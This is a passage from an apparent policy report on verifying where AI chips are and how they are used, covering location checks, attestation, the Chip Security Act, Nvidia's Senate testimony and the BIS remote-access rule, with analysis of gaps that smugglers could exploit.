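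NVIDIA's version uses the same principle. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that estimates a chip's location using confidential computing and communication delays to NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* adds that the update is about as precise as ordinary internet location services. That would often be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data center it is in.

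### CSET's assessment of location checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is the most detailed recent assessment of location checks. It compares methods by accuracy, security, repeatability and how well an outsider can verify the result. It recommends a central system of delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and rates this above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips.

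Inspections are the main alternative, but they become expensive as the number of chips grows. CSET expects delay measurements to cost less and scale better. It describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the IAPS estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a software system for several years. Part of the difference may come from the inspections, which need trained staff as well as servers.

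CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. One limit is that the landmark servers need a reply from the chip, which a smuggler can prevent by disconnecting it from the internet. A disconnected chip in a Chinese data center then looks the same to the servers as one that is switched off.

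A chip's failure to answer a location check can still be a useful clue. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China, using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If those servers had been due to answer landmarks in Malaysia and Singapore, a few weeks without a response would have given investigators a reason to visit. Investigators would have little reason to travel for one unresponsive chip, which may just be broken, but a thousand from the same order would justify the trip. Location checks are therefore better at exposing the diversion of a large cluster than of a few cards.

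CSET also recommends that one organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent third party certified by BIS should run the servers. NVIDIA currently sells the chips and operates the service that checks them, so it could lose a customer by reporting a problem. CSET would let companies try different methods first, and BIS could make the best ones compulsory after a test period.

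### What a limit on run size would need

A chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be providing regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council supports location checks but agrees that they cannot fully reveal how someone uses a chip.

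Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed, which equals about 760 H100s.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s. It might rent 500 to a Chinese company, which is below the limit, or 1,500, which is above it. Each chip's identity, firmware and location would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need to know who rented the chips and how many each customer used.

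A limit on training runs would need still more information. The table compares it with what NVIDIA's products provide.

| Information | Source in NVIDIA's products | Signed by the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Key and certificate | Yes |
| Firmware | Measurements of the chip's state | Yes |
| Location | Operator's enrolment, or signal delay | No; at most, the chip signs its reply to the landmark |
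| Operations performed | Counters in the chip, utilisation readings | No signature described |
| Traffic | NVLink and network readings | No signature described |
| Chips working on the same run | None | No |

NVIDIA's software already collects some of the figures a verifier would need, but utilisation is a poor substitute for an operation count. A chip generating text can be in use all day while performing only a small share of the operations it could, because it spends most of its time reading the model from memory. The same chip might perform many times as many operations during training. Ten thousand H100s in constant use for 90 days could therefore be training a frontier model or running a chatbot with far fewer operations.

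A regulator may be able to use current products without counting operations. A trusted execution environment can attest the program it runs as well as the hardware. The regulator could approve a program for answering customers' questions, and the operator could prove that a server had started that program and no other. The regulator could then exclude that server from its search for large training runs without having to see the customers' data.

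This would work best for a company that runs one stable service on many machines. A research lab that changes its code several times a day would need constant approvals. The approved program would also have to prevent the operator from loading new code or using the program to calculate gradients. Ansari cites an assessment that protected environments can't yet verify the details of a workload for arbitrary programs unless someone inspects the customer's code or data.

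The method also leaves small developers at a disadvantage. A regulator who exempted only approved inference programs would still have to investigate a university that trained a small model on eight GPUs. With a signed operation count, the regulator could clear the university immediately, because eight H100s could perform only about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days.

### When the owner is the party being checked

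Vendors developed confidential computing to protect cloud customers from the cloud operator. The operator has physical access to the chip but usually has little to gain from attacking it, because it wants customers to trust its service. A customer whose attestation check fails can rent from someone else.

An export-control regulator has to check a different party, the chip's owner, who might gain the use of thousands of chips by deceiving it. The regulator also can't end the arrangement as a dissatisfied customer could, because the owner has already bought the hardware.

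Researchers with physical access have defeated some commercial hardware protections. Intel and AMD have responded that their protected environments are not meant to resist such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a product that protects rented servers in a guarded building, but it excludes much of what a determined chip owner could try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments.

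The private key is the main concern for location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel note that someone with physical access could extract the key and use another device to answer the landmark server. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

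Giving each chip its own key provides some protection against large-scale cheating. An owner who wants false reports from 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys, so a slow and costly physical attack may be practical for a few chips but not for a frontier training run. A flaw in shared firmware is more dangerous because the same attack could work on every chip that runs that firmware.

Ansari argues that regulators should aim for tamper evidence rather than wait for a chip that nobody can open. The proposed example to follow is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples. The agency doesn't have to make cheating impossible as long as it has a good chance of detecting it.

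For AI chips, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the attestation records and examine the seals on a random sample. The odds are the same as for sampling chips to find a hidden training run. If an owner had opened 3,000 of the 10,000 chips in a data center, and every opened chip showed a trace, inspecting nine chips would give about a 95% chance of finding an opened one. If the owner had opened only 100, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

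Inspectors must be able to enter the data center, and there must be enough of them. The Atlantic Council reported in 2025 that BIS had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. One person could not routinely check seals across the region, but could visit a data center where hundreds of chips had stopped responding.

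## What experts, industry and governments say about feasibility and acceptance

No company sells an AI chip that signs a count of its own computations, or a pod that limits how much data it can send out. Forecasts of whether such products would work, and whether buyers and governments would accept them, are therefore largely opinion. Many of the people giving these opinions sell chips, regulate them or campaign about them.

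### Ansari's readiness ratings

One of the broader expert assessments is the April 2026 taxonomy by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. It covers 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari collected them from AI governance papers published since 2022 and from engineering research on hardware security, then rated each on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable*: production systems or functional prototypes exist.
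- *Near-term*: engineers still have work to do, but they need no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D*: the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- *Speculative*: the idea has no clear route to a working device.

The table gives the ratings for five ways of monitoring chips.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each company's records cover only its own chips |
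| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | A climate simulation can look like AI training |
| Software that recognises training | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised work |
| Checks on cloud customers' identity | Near-term | Customers can split their work among several companies |
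| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |

Methods that need no change to the chip are the most ready. Ansari concludes that the least mature mechanisms are the ones a treaty would need most: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware. For domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, Ansari would start with the counters already in chips.

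By the same definitions, NVIDIA's signed reports of identity and firmware are already deployable, because customers use them. A cap in network equipment would probably count as near-term, because Amodo has built a prototype of one possible component. A cap built into the chips of a pod has no public prototype, so it could rank no higher than "requires R&D".

These ratings summarise other people's publications, and Ansari did not test any hardware. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings reflect only public information, so they would miss a chip company's secret prototype.

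### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, is the bill in the US Congress that comes closest to requiring attestation. An August draft, on file with the House Rules Committee (2025), gave the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. It can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce would choose among these options, so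 it could rely on audits and never require chips to report anything.

That last condition would make it hard for Commerce to demand a meter or guarantee processor that nobody has built yet. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill does call for the department to study further safeguards and would require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

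None of these provisions limits the speed of a link or the size of a training run. A data center in Malaysia training a frontier model on 10,000 chips could pass every location check, just as a university with eight chips could.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because the smuggler who fooled inspectors and then moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China would have passed an audit announced in advance. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, though Commerce could act sooner.

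By 5 December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved sharply. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Congress still had to publish the final package and vote on it.

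Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict chip-making equipment. Three years earlier, BIS had asked how a bandwidth cap might justify exempting some chips. Congress was now preparing to ban sales of the best chips to China and track those sold elsewhere.

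### "Potentially infeasible" in public, feasible in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course" the company could implement chip tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

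Both sides have an interest, since the association's members would pay for the tracking and Foster wants his bill to pass. The two statements could both be true, because the association speaks for many companies and some may find tracking harder than NVIDIA does. But NVIDIA's conduct supports Foster. It privately demonstrated location software months before the association's statement, and now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence.

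The dispute is only about location tracking. NVIDIA's ability to locate a chip is no evidence that it could build a bandwidth cap that the chip's owner could not bypass, though an association that exaggerated the difficulty of tracking might also exaggerate the difficulty of caps.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators wanted to know about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible smuggling, and about Huang's relationship with one of its former executives.

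Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that NVIDIA had found "no diversion". He said his earlier statements were truthful because NVIDIA's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

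Yet NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, five months before that interview. Huang testified that he learned of the decision later. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that NVIDIA imposed the ban because, when it tried to check shipments, Huang said it got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NVIDIA says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

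Huang's admission deserves more weight than his earlier denial because he made it under oath and against his company's interest. He also said computers often stay packed for weeks or months after they reach a data center. A boxed chip has no power, so it cannot answer a landmark server or sign a report, and a smuggler could move it during that time without being tracked. Regulators would need to inspect the chips until they were running, or set a deadline for switching them on.

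In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He offered to share information with the government but did not propose limits on links or training runs. At the hearing, he blamed a long supply chain in which the smugglers might be the customers of a customer's customer.

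The hearings also raised doubts about who at NVIDIA was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as in charge of it, but Teter told them he was not. This strengthens the case for the independent verifier that CSET recommends. NVIDIA says it will now appoint a chief compliance officer.

### Fear of remote shutdown and hidden access

China's government has raised the most prominent objection. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

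NVIDIA denied it. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog a few days later that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that any secret way into a chip would eventually help hackers, citing the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. He distinguished such hardware from optional software that users control, such as phone-finding features.

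China has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, including its support for domestic manufacturers. But its concern is reasonable, since American officials were discussing such functions. NVIDIA's distinction has also become harder to maintain, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some foreign customers.

A location check does not need a shutdown function. A bandwidth cap fixed at the factory needs no outside control after the sale either, although an adjustable cap does.

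A foreign buyer could fairly call offline licensing a kill switch, even if the manufacturer published every detail of the design. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, Newsroom America reports. Such a law could rely on paper licences or on chips that check for a licence, and the choice would matter a great deal to foreign buyers.

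The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill does not require any particular technology. It says that audits could cover data centers without an internet connection, and that companies rather than the government would prove where their chips were. This should reassure a Singaporean bank more than a Chinese ministry, which would expect the US government to be able to compel an American company to cooperate.

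### Privacy and control of the keys

A report that contains only a signal delay reveals a chip's rough location. A total of the bytes that left a pod reveals little about a customer's work, although daily totals could show a competitor when the customer's business was growing. Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA much more data than either of these. A law could protect customers by specifying the few readings a verifier needs and forbidding the supplier to use them for anything but verification.

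Inspections avoid continuous reporting but give outsiders access to the building. Checks on customers can be even more intrusive, because a cloud company must find out who its customers are and who owns them.

Whoever controls the signing keys for chip licences could abuse them. A government could withhold licences from another country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. The American government's quick reversal on H20 chip exports in 2025 gives buyers reason to worry.

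Petrie's suggestion of requiring signatures from several regulators would reduce this risk. If a licence needed signatures from any three of five governments, no single government could stop a country's chips or release chips that the others wanted stopped. The governments would first have to agree on which five would sign. China would be very unlikely to accept a group made up of the United States and its allies, and Congress might not accept one that included China.

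A cap without adjustable settings gives nobody this power, so foreign buyers may accept it more readily than licensing. But it also means nobody can correct the limit when pods become faster or training methods improve.

### Lost sales to Chinese chipmakers

Huang has long argued that export restrictions help China's chip industry. At the Senate hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted him as telling investors in May 2025 that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). Supporters expect Huawei to take the customers NVIDIA loses, and the argument has persuaded President Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*.

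NVIDIA now has little business in China left to lose from tighter rules on its best chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August company statement that revenue from Chinese data centers was close to zero. Eastland adds that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October and has stopped selling the licensed H200 there.

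The argument matters more in countries where NVIDIA can still sell freely. A Malaysian company that dislikes tracking could buy from Huawei instead. For most honest buyers, though, a location check is a small nuisance compared with switching suppliers and rewriting software. The Standard expects the Chip Security Act to create compliance costs for NVIDIA but gives no figure for them.

A tight bandwidth cap would make a chip much less useful for large-scale training, so a buyer who could get an uncapped Chinese chip of similar quality would have good reason to prefer it. But BIS's original idea was to offer capped chips to buyers who could not otherwise get a controlled chip. NVIDIA could then make sales that a ban prevents, and compete with Huawei for customers who mainly want inference. It would lose sales only where a capped chip replaced an unrestricted one.

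### Chips already in use

The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covers products that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad would apparently not need a security mechanism until its owner sold it.

Firmware updates would reach only chips whose owners cooperate, and waiting for old chips to become uneconomic would take years. The remaining option is to regulate the companies that operate the chips.

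### The remote-access rule

In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two weeks earlier, BIS had issued a rule against this, which regulates the supply of computing power without changing the chips.

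The rule's licensing threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s, provided to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data center operator that starts providing this much computing power to a restricted customer needs a license even for chips it bought years ago.

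The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released it. Operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). By comparison, the estimates for deploying new security hardware range from almost four years to eight years.

The rule also covers a company that trains a model for a Chinese firm, so customers cannot avoid it simply by using an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. NVIDIA and the data centers it supplies therefore both have a reason to question their customers closely.

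The threshold exempts small users, but it measures how much computing power a customer can use rather than the size of any one run. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to answer customers' questions is over the limit, even if it never trains a model. (The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, notes The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).)

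A customer just below the limit could still do substantial training. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.6 × 10^24 in a year, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in less than five months.

The limit is looser for newer chips that can compute with 4-bit numbers. TPP weights each operation by its bit length, so a limit of 12 million allows four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A customer who could train entirely with 4-bit numbers might perform up to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days without a licence.

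The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider does not send the user any product, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that lost business could cite that history in court. Congress could settle the question through the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access.

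NVIDIA warned in July that the proposed restrictions could have "a material impact on our business". It now says it will apply the rule worldwide and supports writing it into law. It announced this the day before Congress first questioned Huang, so its support may not last, but a law would bind the company even if it changed its position.

Dividing a run among unrelated cloud companies could be the hardest evasion to detect. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies and train one model with a low-communication method. The 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, before any loss of efficiency. The ten sites should count as linked because they share a workload, but each company would see only a customer below the limit. Ansari considers coordination between cloud companies the main difficulty with identity checks. To find this run, BIS would have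 to combine all ten companies' customer records and recognise the developer behind each account, which may be in the name of a different subsidiary.
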